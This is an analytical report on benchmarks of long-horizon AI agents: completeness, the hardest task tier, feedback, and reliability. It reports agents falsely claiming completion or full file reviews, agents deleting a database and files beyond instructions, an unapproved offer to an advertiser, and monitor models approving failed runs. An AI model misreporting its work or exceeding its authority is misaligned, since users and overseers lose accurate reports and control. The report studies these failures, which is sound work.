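Missing deliverables seem to account for a smaller share of agents' failures than they once did. Incomplete work was common in the first Remote Labor Index results, but every system that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *DeliverBench* scored higher on completeness than on any other quality. The benchmark has 11 projects, such as financial due diligence and the drafting of legal contracts, in which new files and client feedback arrive as the agent works. Across seven systems, the final packages averaged 75.8 out of 100 for completeness, 58.7 for correctness and 54.4 for usability. Opus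 5 had the best overall score, 65.0.

Many of the remaining errors came from changes that agents recorded but did not apply everywhere they were needed. In one project, a client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent, running GLM 5.2, put the correct amount in its change note but left the old one in the table used for the calculations. In an audit project, GPT-5.6 Sol warned in its summary that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but its detailed workpaper still described the sample as complete. All seven systems responded to the reviewers' comments in that project, but only four passed the check on whether they had updated the other affected files.

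*OSWorld 2.0* found similar problems in Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They could operate programs and write code, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it properly. Each model studied spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing errors.

The kind of feedback an agent gets may explain part of this. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents often overlook their own mistakes but recover because the environment exposes them. Agents that operate desktop programs are more likely to notice a mistake and stay stuck. A failed software test usually points to the problem, but a 3D program will save a bracket of the wrong shape without warning.

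Newer agents can sometimes make substantial repairs to their earlier work. In one *DeliverBench* project, a forensic investigation, Opus 5 failed to submit a required workbook of transactions and scored zero for that step. It noticed the gap during the next step, rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 rows, and finished with the highest score on the project, 84.1. This is only one case, but an agent that never checked its earlier files would have continued the investigation without the workbook.

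Even strong models still make simple format errors. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of large computational biology tasks, Opus 5 came seventh, largely because it broke the output rules on three tasks. On one, it replaced the required column names with its own, so the grader treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 would have come second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rules weren't unreasonable, since most of the other models followed them.

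### False reports of completion

A failure does more harm when the agent reports success, because the user has less reason to check. Some of these false reports are honest mistakes. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has a separate label for runs in which the agent had evidence that its work was correct, such as a passing test of its own, but the benchmark's grader rejected the work. In these runs the agent checked its work, but the check was too weak.

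Agents also stop with much of the task undone. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents ended 124 runs before their time was up. The average score on these runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.51 out of 1, depending on the model.

Estimates of how often agents falsely report success vary widely. Advani used AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, graded by checking the apps' databases. Agents designed to signal when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), which simulates a workplace, GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have completed a task without acting on it in 27.5% of its attempts. The next-highest rate was 14.8%. Both *AutoBuddy* rates come from small, cheap models, so they are weak evidence about the best agents.

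For stronger models, the best evidence comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as a company's billing software or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

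| Model | Runs that left files unread | Misleading reports among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 95% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The files together fit in each model's context window, so lack of room doesn't explain why agents skipped some. But the study has only five scenarios. The researchers designed them to demand thorough reading after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower.

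Anthropic's own tests give a much better impression. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic asked models to describe a coding session that had ended with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures were already visible to the model. An agent that leaves a file unread gets no error message, so to report the omission it has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. Newer Claude models seem much more honest about visible failures, but agents still often fail to disclose work they skipped. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, since a grader who sees only the report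 can't tell whether the agent did the work.

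## Why have the hardest and longest tasks resisted agents, and do they still?

Agents still fail most of the Last-Exam tier, the 38 public tasks that Agents' Last Exam v1 classed as hardest. In June 2026, no system passed more than one of them. Claude Opus 5.5 later passed six.

### Results on the 38 tasks

In the June results, four of the main combinations of model and harness passed one task each, or 2.6%, and the others passed none. The first version of the paper by Sun and colleagues gave 2.6% as the tier's average pass rate, which can't be right because it was the highest score and most systems scored zero. The June 12 version gives the average as below 1%.

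Snorkel AI's archived v1 leaderboard includes newer models. Of its 45 systems, 21 passed none of the 38 tasks, nine passed one, and 15 passed at least two. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how much partial credit each system earned on the tasks it failed.

| Model and harness | Tasks passed, of 38 | Mean score | Average credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ALE-Claw (best mean score in June) | 1 | 12.8% | 10% |
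| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 6 | 33.9% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 5 | 26.7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 5 | 19.7% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 4 | 27.4% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 4 | 23.2% | 14% |

A cheap model can pass a few of these tasks. Running GPT-6 Luna on the whole tier cost $7 in model fees, compared with $380 for Opus 5.5.

Snorkel AI lists only overall scores for v1.1, so its leaderboard doesn't show how Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6.2 Astra did on the tier's remaining tasks. The revision may also have removed much of the tier, since GPT-6 Astra averaged an estimated 3% or so on the removed tasks, far below its 27.4% on the tier. A high overall score on v1.1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the tasks that were hardest in June.

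### How much can 38 tasks show?

The usual standard error works badly for a low pass rate on a small set. For an agent that passes nothing, it gives an error of zero, as if the agent were certain to fail every similar task. Wilson's method avoids this. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, its 95% range is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The range is about 7% to 30% for six passes out of 38, about 0.5% to 13% for one pass, and 0% to 9% for none. The ranges for one and six passes overlap, so the totals alone don't prove that Opus 5.5 is better than the best systems from June.

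Comparing agents on the same tasks gives stronger evidence. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 passed none of the 38 tasks, and the newer Opus 5.5 passed six. If the two models were equally good, all six differences would favor the same model about 3% of the time. Opus 5.5 had the best result of 45 systems, so it probably had some good luck. But nine systems on the archived leaderboard passed at least four tasks, and luck is unlikely to explain all nine results.

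### Were the tasks chosen because agents failed them?

Sun and colleagues describe the tier as the hardest workflows, "on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate". The description gives no cutoff and defines the tier by agents' results rather than by features of the work, such as the number of steps or the hours an expert would need. If they used the June results to choose the tier, the June scores had to be close to zero.

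Singling out the tasks that no agent passed can make ordinary tasks look impossible. Suppose that 152 tasks were equally hard, and that each of ten agents had a 20% chance of passing any given task. About 16 tasks (152 × 0.8¹⁰) would have no passes just by chance, but an eleventh agent of the same ability would pass about three of them.

New runs of the June systems can help show how much of the tier's difficulty was luck of this kind. In the June paper, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 passed none of the tier's 38 tasks. On the archived leaderboard they passed one, one and three, and their results differ enough from the paper's to suggest that they were run again. That is five passes in 114 attempts, or about 4%, compared with their overall pass rates of 26% to 27%. Bad luck therefore explains a little of the June record, but the tasks were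 still harder for these agents. Some of the improvement may come from new settings, since the cost of the tier run tripled for Opus 4.8 and rose about two and a half times for Fable 5.

The newer models are an even better test because their results couldn't have influenced the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 52.2% of the Near-Term tasks, 30.9% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and 10.5% of the Last-Exam tasks. Opus 5.5's pass rates follow the same order. The Last-Exam tasks therefore share something that makes them hard for agents in general.

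The tier is made up of the tasks agents did worst on in the middle of 2026. These aren't necessarily hard for people, although the name "Last Exam" suggests a ranking by human difficulty. Some, such as calculating the vibrations of a crystal or planning a spacecraft's path under weak thrust, require years of training. But the tier also includes copying figures from a company's annual filing into a fixed structure, which an accountant would probably find tedious rather than difficult.

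### Strict grading

The mean scores show that agents did not come close to finishing every task. A tier's near-zero pass rate wouldn't establish this by itself, because a full pass requires full credit.

Opus 5.5 earned about 12.9 points out of 38, with one point for each full pass and a fraction for each partial success. Its six full passes leave about 6.9 points for the other 32 tasks. At most eight of those tasks could have scored 80% or more, because nine would need at least 7.2 points. Lowering the pass mark to 80% would therefore raise its pass rate from 15.8% to at most 37%. By the same calculation, as many as 25 of the 31 failures on the Near-Term tasks could have scored at least 80%.

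Gates weaken this argument, because nearly finished work that fails a gate scores zero and lowers the mean as well as the pass rate. Opus 5 passed five tasks, one fewer than Opus 5.5, but earned only 8% of the credit on the rest. It may have failed many gates, or its work may have been poor. Poor work is more likely, because Sediqin and colleagues looked for good work that lost its credit to unstated packaging rules and found none in the public tasks they examined.

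### The five-hour limit

In June, only 6.4% of the runs on the tier reached the five-hour limit, equivalent to two or three tasks out of 38. That was twice the share in the other tiers. The runs that reached the limit scored 1.3% on average, compared with 7.0% for those that ended earlier.

Given those figures, extra time could have raised the average score across all runs from about 6.6% to at most about 13%, and only if every run that reached the time limit had earned full credit. The great majority of low scores came from agents that stopped on their own with time remaining.

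The five-hour limit may matter more now, because newer agents work longer. Opus 5.5 averaged 136 minutes per Last-Exam task and Kimi K3 in Claude Code averaged 159, so a fair number of their runs could be reaching the limit. Sun and colleagues' figures cover only the June systems, so a longer limit might help today's agents more than it would have helped those.

### Unfamiliar software

Graphical programs are another possible obstacle, since agents often avoid them. Sun and colleagues identify 105 public tasks that an agent can attempt using only the command line on a Linux machine. These tasks include 20 of the 38 Last-Exam tasks. If graphical software were the main problem, agents should do much better on these 20 than on the other 18.

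Agents did only slightly better on the command-line tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 13.1% on those 20 tasks and 11.2% on all 38, so it averaged about 9% on the other 18. It passed none of the 38. Five other systems attempted the 20 command-line tasks and also passed none.

Later results from the whole benchmark fit this explanation even less well. Snorkel AI lists a separate ranking that matches the 105 command-line tasks, and Opus 5.5 passed 36 of those. It passed 58 of the 152 tasks overall, so it must have passed 22 of the other 47. Its pass rate was therefore 34% on the command-line tasks and 47% on the rest. The two groups contain different kinds of work, so this doesn't show that agents find graphical programs easy, but using one is not what makes a task hard in general.

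### Length and accumulated errors

The most common explanation for failure on long tasks is that errors accumulate. Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step job 36% of the time and a 60-step job 5% of the time.

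| Mistakes that remain, per step | 20 steps | 60 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 96% | 89% | 67% |

The model shows how small improvements can greatly raise an agent's success rate on long tasks. If an agent makes mistakes on 5% of steps but finds and repairs four out of five of them, only 1% of steps are left with an uncorrected mistake. Its success rate on a 60-step job rises from 5% to 55%, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

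Checking and repair also contradict the model's main assumption that any mistake is final. In real work, a mistake does lasting damage only if nobody notices it before the work is handed over. Two jobs with the same number of steps can therefore have very different success rates if mistakes are easier to notice in one than in the other.

Real mistakes aren't independent either. One task in the tier asks the agent to download 1,500 annual reports from East Money, a Chinese financial website, and collect records of each company's core technical staff in one workbook. If errors on each report were independent and full credit required every report to be right, the agent would need an error rate of at most about one in 2,200 reports to have an even chance of passing. But an agent would normally write a script. A script that misreads one layout fails on every report with that layout, and one correction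 fixes them all. The task has many items, but success may depend on only a few decisions.

Agents' working times give a rough test of the error model. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of work, its pass rate on tasks that take it three times as long should be the cube of its pass rate on the shorter tasks. The table uses each agent's times and pass rate on the Near-Term tasks to predict its pass rate on the Last-Exam tier.

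| Model | Minutes per task, Near-Term → Last-Exam | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 → 136 | 18% | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 → 62 | 17% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32 → 93 | 14% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 → 119 | 7% | 13.2% |

With only 38 tasks, all four predictions are close enough to the results to be consistent with the model. The model predicts less accurately on the Full-Spectrum tier. Opus 5.5 spent only about 20% longer on those tasks than on the Near-Term ones, so the model predicts a pass rate of 47%, but Opus 5.5 passed 33%. Some tasks must be harder for reasons other than the amount of work.

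An agent's own working time is also a flawed measure of a task's length, because an agent that is stuck may keep trying for hours. The task then takes long because it is hard. The time a skilled person would need is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

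The tasks a model can be trusted with are shorter than its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If mistakes arrived at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 1.6 hours, and 95% only on tasks of about 22 minutes. Placing the Last-Exam tier on such a scale would require measuring how long experts take on each of its 38 tasks. Sun and colleagues give a range of hours to weeks for the whole benchmark, which doesn't show whether the tier's tasks are longer than the rest.

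### Long tasks that agents complete

*OSWorld 2.0*, the set of 108 long computer tasks, shows that agents can often get through hundreds of actions. In early results, the best model, Opus 4.7, completed only 18.2% of the tasks. According to Snorkel AI, Opus 5 has since completed 44.3% at its maximum effort setting, with a limit of 500 steps per task. Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.3%.

In the simple error model, an agent that used all 500 steps would need a 99.8% chance of getting each step right to succeed 44% of the time. Many tasks probably take fewer steps, but even a 200-step task would require 99.6%. Either the agent almost never makes a mistake, which seems unlikely given how often agents fail much shorter tasks, or most of its mistakes do no lasting harm.

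More reasoning may also help on long tasks. Opus 5 completed 36.9% at its high reasoning setting, 7.4 points less than at maximum, though with 108 tasks some of that gap could be luck. The choice of tasks also matters a lot, even among sets of long computer work. Opus 5 completed 44% of *OSWorld 2.0*, 32% of Agents' Last Exam v1 and 13% of the Last-Exam tier.

### EdgeBench and the role of feedback

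The best evidence that length alone doesn't make tasks too hard for agents comes from *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional office work, mathematics and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. By the researchers' records, human experts take 57.2 hours per task on average and up to 320.

The main difference from Agents' Last Exam is that agents get feedback from the grader as they work. An agent can run its own tests in its workspace, and it can submit its current files to a separate machine that runs hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The agent then continues from where it left off. Nineteen of the tasks are based on office work that would take a professional about three full days, and many of these imitate a client's review with several rounds of comments on a deliverable.

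ByteDance Seed ran five models on every task three times and recorded the best score each had reached so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the agent has been working, *S*max is the score it would eventually approach, *t*mid is the time it needs to reach half that score, and β controls how steep the curve is. If *t*mid were two hours and β were 1, the agent would reach 50% of *S*max after two hours, 71% after five and 86% after twelve. Curves fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100. The same kind of curve fitted runs of 28 and 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks.

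The researchers explain the curve by picturing a task as a network of small achievements, where each one an agent unlocks makes its neighbors easier to unlock. In the simplest version, every achievement helps all the others equally, and the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share already unlocked. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left. Measured against the logarithm of time, this produces exactly the curve above. In the error model, by contrast, each additional step is another chance to ruin the job.

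The curve is smooth partly because it averages 134 tasks, which hides the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. It also tracks the best score so far, which can't fall even if the agent's current work gets worse. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. There is therefore good evidence that scores keep rising and then level off, but weak evidence that this particular formula is the right one.

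*EdgeBench* also found that one continuous run did better than several independent restarts, so agents were learning something during the run that a restart would have lost. If accumulated mistakes were the main problem, restarting should have helped. *EdgeBench* estimates that the speed at which agents learn within a task has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025.

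GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, two of the five models in *EdgeBench*, kept improving their work there for 12 hours. Yet in June, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed none of the Last-Exam tasks. They can't have failed because the models stop working well after an hour or two. Agents' Last Exam grades the files only once, after the agent has stopped, so an agent with a plausible but wrong result gets no sign of the error.

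This comparison is limited because ByteDance Seed looked for tasks that reward repeated improvement and left out those that depend mainly on vision or graphical programs. It also chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the top score, so *EdgeBench* shows that agents make progress on long work, not that they finish it. The agents also received frequent scores from a hidden grader, which is more help than most professionals get, although a lawyer or an engineer usually has a colleague who reviews a draft.

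### Could the tasks be faulty?

Some of the 38 tasks may be impossible to pass as written. A wrong reference output or a missing instruction would make every agent fail, so flawed tasks would accumulate in a tier made up of tasks that agents fail. Terminal-Bench suggests this risk is real, since after its repairs no task remained that every agent had failed.

Sediqin and colleagues tested the graders in Agents' Last Exam, which isn't the same as checking whether an expert could pass each task. Mercor's expert audits of the APEX-Agents tasks came closer. In a similar audit of the Last-Exam tier, a second expert could do each task with only the files and instructions given to the agent, and the grader could then score the result. If the expert failed too, the team would have to decide whether the expert or the task was at fault.

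Opus 5.5 passed six tasks, so at least those six are possible, unless it found a way around the grader. The number of sound tasks is probably much higher, because different agents may have passed different ones and a task can be both sound and very hard. But until someone audits the remaining tasks, nobody can say how many of Opus 5.5's 32 failures reflect the agent's own limits.

### Which explanations fit best?

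Selection best explains why the June scores were so close to zero, but it can't explain why models released later still do much worse on these tasks than on the others. The time limit, graphical software and the strict standard for a full pass each seem to have had only a small effect, at least in June.

The remaining gap most likely exists because the tier has many long jobs in which an early mistake produces no visible error. This explanation fits the agents' longer working times, the low partial credit on failed tasks, the contrast with *EdgeBench*, and documented failures such as the mold simulation, where the agent reported estimates without finishing the calculation. But the evidence is indirect, and a lack of expert knowledge would produce some of the same results, because an agent that doesn't know what a correct answer looks like can't notice that its own is wrong.

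An experiment could test whether agents fail because they don't know how to do the work or because they don't notice their mistakes. A reviewer could look at an agent's work two or three times during a Last-Exam task and point out that something is wrong without explaining how to fix it. A sharp rise in the pass rate would mean the agent had the knowledge but had missed its mistakes. If the rate barely changed, the agent probably lacked the knowledge. The reviewer shouldn't reveal the grader's numerical score, since an agent could adjust its answers until the score went up without doing the calculation.

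### Unsolved, rarely solved and unreliably solved

A low pass rate can describe three situations, which leaderboard totals mix together. A task is unsolved if no agent has ever passed it, rarely solved if only one or two systems can pass it, and unreliably solved if the same system passes on some attempts and fails on others.

Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks. It may be able to do those six every time and the other 32 never, or it may have a 16% chance of passing each of the 38. Running the agent on all the tasks five times would distinguish these cases. In the first case, it would pass the same six tasks in every run. In the second, it would pass about 22 different tasks at least once, and almost certainly none of them all five times.

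The truth is probably somewhere in between. In APEX-Agents, agents passed many more tasks at least once in eight attempts than they passed all eight times. There are hints of the same inconsistency in the tier. GPT-5.5 passed one task in each of ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid but none in OpenClaw. In Codex, it passed none in the June results but one on the archived leaderboard. If the task was the same each time, GPT-5.5 can do it, but not reliably. If the tasks were different, GPT-5.5 can do more of the tier than any single result suggests.

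What developers should do next depends on whether agents never solve a task or solve it unreliably. An unsolved task needs an audit first, and then perhaps a more capable model or an expert's instructions. If an agent solves a task only some of the time, it already has the ability, and the problem is getting a good result every time. Running the agent several times helps only if someone can tell which result is correct.

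## What separates a useful agent from one that could be left to do the job?

An agent can save an expert time even if it fails most of its tasks, as long as the expert can recognize the failures quickly. An agent left to work alone must be much more reliable, because nobody is there to throw out its bad work.

### Useful despite failing most tasks

Suppose a job takes an expert eight hours, reviewing an agent's attempt takes one hour, and 40% of attempts are good enough to use. The expert reviews the agent's attempt first and does the job themselves if it isn't good enough. The average time is 1 + 0.6 × 8, or 5.8 hours, which saves 2.2 hours even though the agent usually fails. If the review takes four hours, the average is 4 + 0.6 × 8, or 8.8 hours, which is longer than doing the job without the agent.

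If the job takes *H* hours by hand, the review takes *R* hours, and a share *w* of attempts are usable, the average time is:

*R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Trying the agent saves time whenever its success rate, *w*, is greater than *R*/*H*, the review time divided by the time a person would take to do the job. If reviewing an eight-hour job takes one hour, the agent has to succeed more than 12.5% of the time. If the review takes four hours, it has to succeed more than half the time. Review time depends on the work. An editor can check a short sound clip by listening to it, but checking a valuation may mean rebuilding part of it.

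The formula assumes that the expert catches every failure. This makes the agent look better than it is, because a mistake the expert misses can waste far more than eight hours. The formula also treats failed work as worthless, which underrates the agent, since some failed spreadsheets need only a small repair.

### GDPval's estimates of the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation with measured review times and added the time the model takes to run. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a deliverable. A model therefore must succeed on about 27% of tasks to save any time. The table shows how many times faster the work gets under three assumptions.

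| Model | Win rate | No review | Try once, then do it by hand | Retry until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional, but reviewing its work and redoing the failures cut the advantage to 12%, or about 44 minutes per task. The cost of the work also fell by a factor of 1.18. GPT-4o slowed professionals down because it succeeded too rarely to make up for the time they spent reviewing its work.

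The last column is less certain. It is calculated as if a model had the same chance of success on every task, but a model may fail some tasks every time, however often the professional retries. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve the request after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

These estimates count a deliverable as a success only if it beat the professional's, although many of the losing ones were usable. If professionals had accepted 80% of GPT-5's work, roughly the share the experts' later ratings imply, the average time would have fallen to about 194 minutes, less than half the 404 minutes needed without the model. But even a perfect agent would make the work only 3.7 times as fast (404/109) if someone still reviewed everything. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from shortening or skipping reviews.

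The estimates also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, or about one in 55 of all its deliverables. These were harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. At 44 minutes saved per task, 55 tasks save about 40 hours. If reviewers missed all such mistakes, the savings would disappear if each one did harm equivalent to more than 40 hours of work on average. If reviewers caught nine out of ten, the threshold for each missed mistake would rise to 400 hours, which a wrong diagnosis could easily exceed.

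### Success on every attempt

An agent working alone gets one attempt at each piece of work, so a high average success rate is of little use if nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Researchers measure consistency by running each task several times and counting the tasks the agent completes every time.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as issuing a refund or updating an insurance claim. A simulated customer or employee gives some of the facts only if the agent asks. Software then checks the company's records, and the agent fails if it has changed anything it shouldn't have.

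*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday among colleagues played by language models. The 100 tasks are technically easy, and the difficulty comes from working with the colleagues, for example in knowing whose approval is needed. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also tests business work and requires an agent to follow the proper process as well as reach the goal.

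| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50.0% | 3 |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% | 3 |

Opus 5's result is better than it may look, because it passed nearly half the tasks 20 times in a row and its failures were concentrated in the others. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass any given task 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. An employer who knew which tasks were in the reliable half could consider handing those over. Kimi K3's average was only nine points lower, but it was reliable on far fewer tasks.

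Even 20 successes in a row on a task don't prove that an agent is reliable at it, because an agent with a 14% chance of failing each attempt would have such a streak about 5% of the time.

Coding agents differ in the same way. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where an agent has to keep building on its own code, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17 of 69 tasks at least once in four attempts and Gemini 4 Argon solved 19. On the tasks each agent solved at least once, Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 72% of its attempts, compared with 37% for Argon. Argon might be the better choice for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the best, and Fable 5.1 for one who can't.

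Scores on single attempts have risen quickly. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents, well above the 68.6% that led in September. It is less clear that consistency has kept pace. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They measured consistency on each task as:

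(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the success rate. Consistency stayed low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

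The newest models in that study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the current leaders. The later results for Opus 5 suggest that some newer models are fairly consistent on business tasks.

### Errors that cost more than the task

Two agents can fail equally often but do very different amounts of damage, since one may leave a report unfinished while the other deletes the data. Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of errors separately instead of averaging it into their overall measure, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could still cause a disaster the other 1%. They mention an AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

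In the customer service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke the rules least often, and severe violations were rare. But each model had only 130 runs, on 26 tasks. Even if an agent caused no severe violation in 130 independent runs, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, or 23 per 1,000 customers. The actual runs are weaker evidence because they repeated the same 26 tasks. For comparison, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

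A larger test can detect rarer errors. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although no task asked them to. GPT-5.2 did so in 21 of its runs, or about one in 180. A pass rate alone would not reveal such deletions, because the rubrics list only what each task requires.

In office work, a serious error may be a single email. In one of the tasks from Barres and colleagues, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the schedule and informed everyone correctly. But in two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. It could have learned from the advertiser's contract, which was in its files, that it needed approval. In one of those attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received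 it.

Agents in that benchmark passed 92.8% of the checks that were difficult only for technical reasons, but 61.3% of the organizational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret. A common failure was refusing to share a secret but hinting at what it was.

Greater capability alone may not fix this. When models had more time to reason, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often. Across 15 models, general ability correlated only 0.30 with success at keeping confidences, compared with 0.87 for success on other checks. The 0.30 figure rests on only 36 checks, and human reviewers and the AI judge agreed least on those checks.

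### Knowing when to ask

An agent left to do a job needs to recognize when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that a task requires and gives the agent a way to ask for it. Agents almost never succeeded without that option, which confirms that the missing information mattered. Even when they could ask, they rarely did so at the right time. Training a fairly small model to ask better questions improved its judgment, so this weakness may be easier to fix than a lack of expertise.

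An agent can ask for help too often. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes that coding agents make when something blocks their work. An agent may keep trying after it has enough evidence that it can't succeed, or it may hand the problem back when it could still have fixed it. An agent that avoids the first mistake by stopping at every obstacle would leave most of the work to its user.

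An agent could also help by saying how confident it is in each deliverable. Rabanser and colleagues tested such statements for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so work given 80% confidence is correct 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident in its successes than in its failures.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for saving review time. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer still has to check all 100. If the agent could identify 50 deliverables that were certain to be correct, the reviewer would only have to check the other 50. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved in customer service but not on GAIA, a set of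 more open-ended assistant tasks.

### Can anyone rely on the agent's report?

A manager who doesn't inspect the work has to rely on the agent's account of it, but agents often fail to disclose work they skipped, as the tests with unread files showed. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so an activity log with no error message was poor evidence that the work was complete or correct.

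Employers could have a second model supervise the first, but that may not help with mistakes of judgment. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing them the benchmark's checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the runs that had failed. In 39% of the cases where a model let pass a failed check that human reviewers had rated fair, the model described the agent's action and approved of it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, defended the unapproved offer to the advertiser because "the slot is hers to schedule".

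An agent has no reason to report a mistake it doesn't recognize. A supervisor therefore needs both a record of what the agent did and the organization's actual rules, such as who can approve a sale.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set minimum results for each measure before they start, then report repeated success, rule-breaking, and the frequency and severity of errors separately. Setting the minimums first makes it harder to excuse a bad result later, and reporting the measures separately prevents a high success rate from hiding a serious risk. The right minimum depends on the work. Misfiling one in a hundred newsletters might be acceptable, but misdirecting one in a hundred payments would not be.

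### How would professionals score?

The main results of Agents' Last Exam include only agents, so readers can't tell how a professional would score with the same files and grader. GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% of the tasks. If a professional would pass 50%, the agent is about as reliable as a person by this standard, but if a professional would pass 95%, it is far behind. An expert's reference output shows that someone could do the work, but not how often another expert would match it.

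GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare agents' work on each task with a single finished deliverable from a professional, who could revise it before handing it in. Neither benchmark measures how often a second professional would fail. When experts redid part of APEX-Agents from scratch, Vidgen and colleagues found and corrected minor problems in 10% of those tasks, but they report only how long the experts took, not their pass rate.

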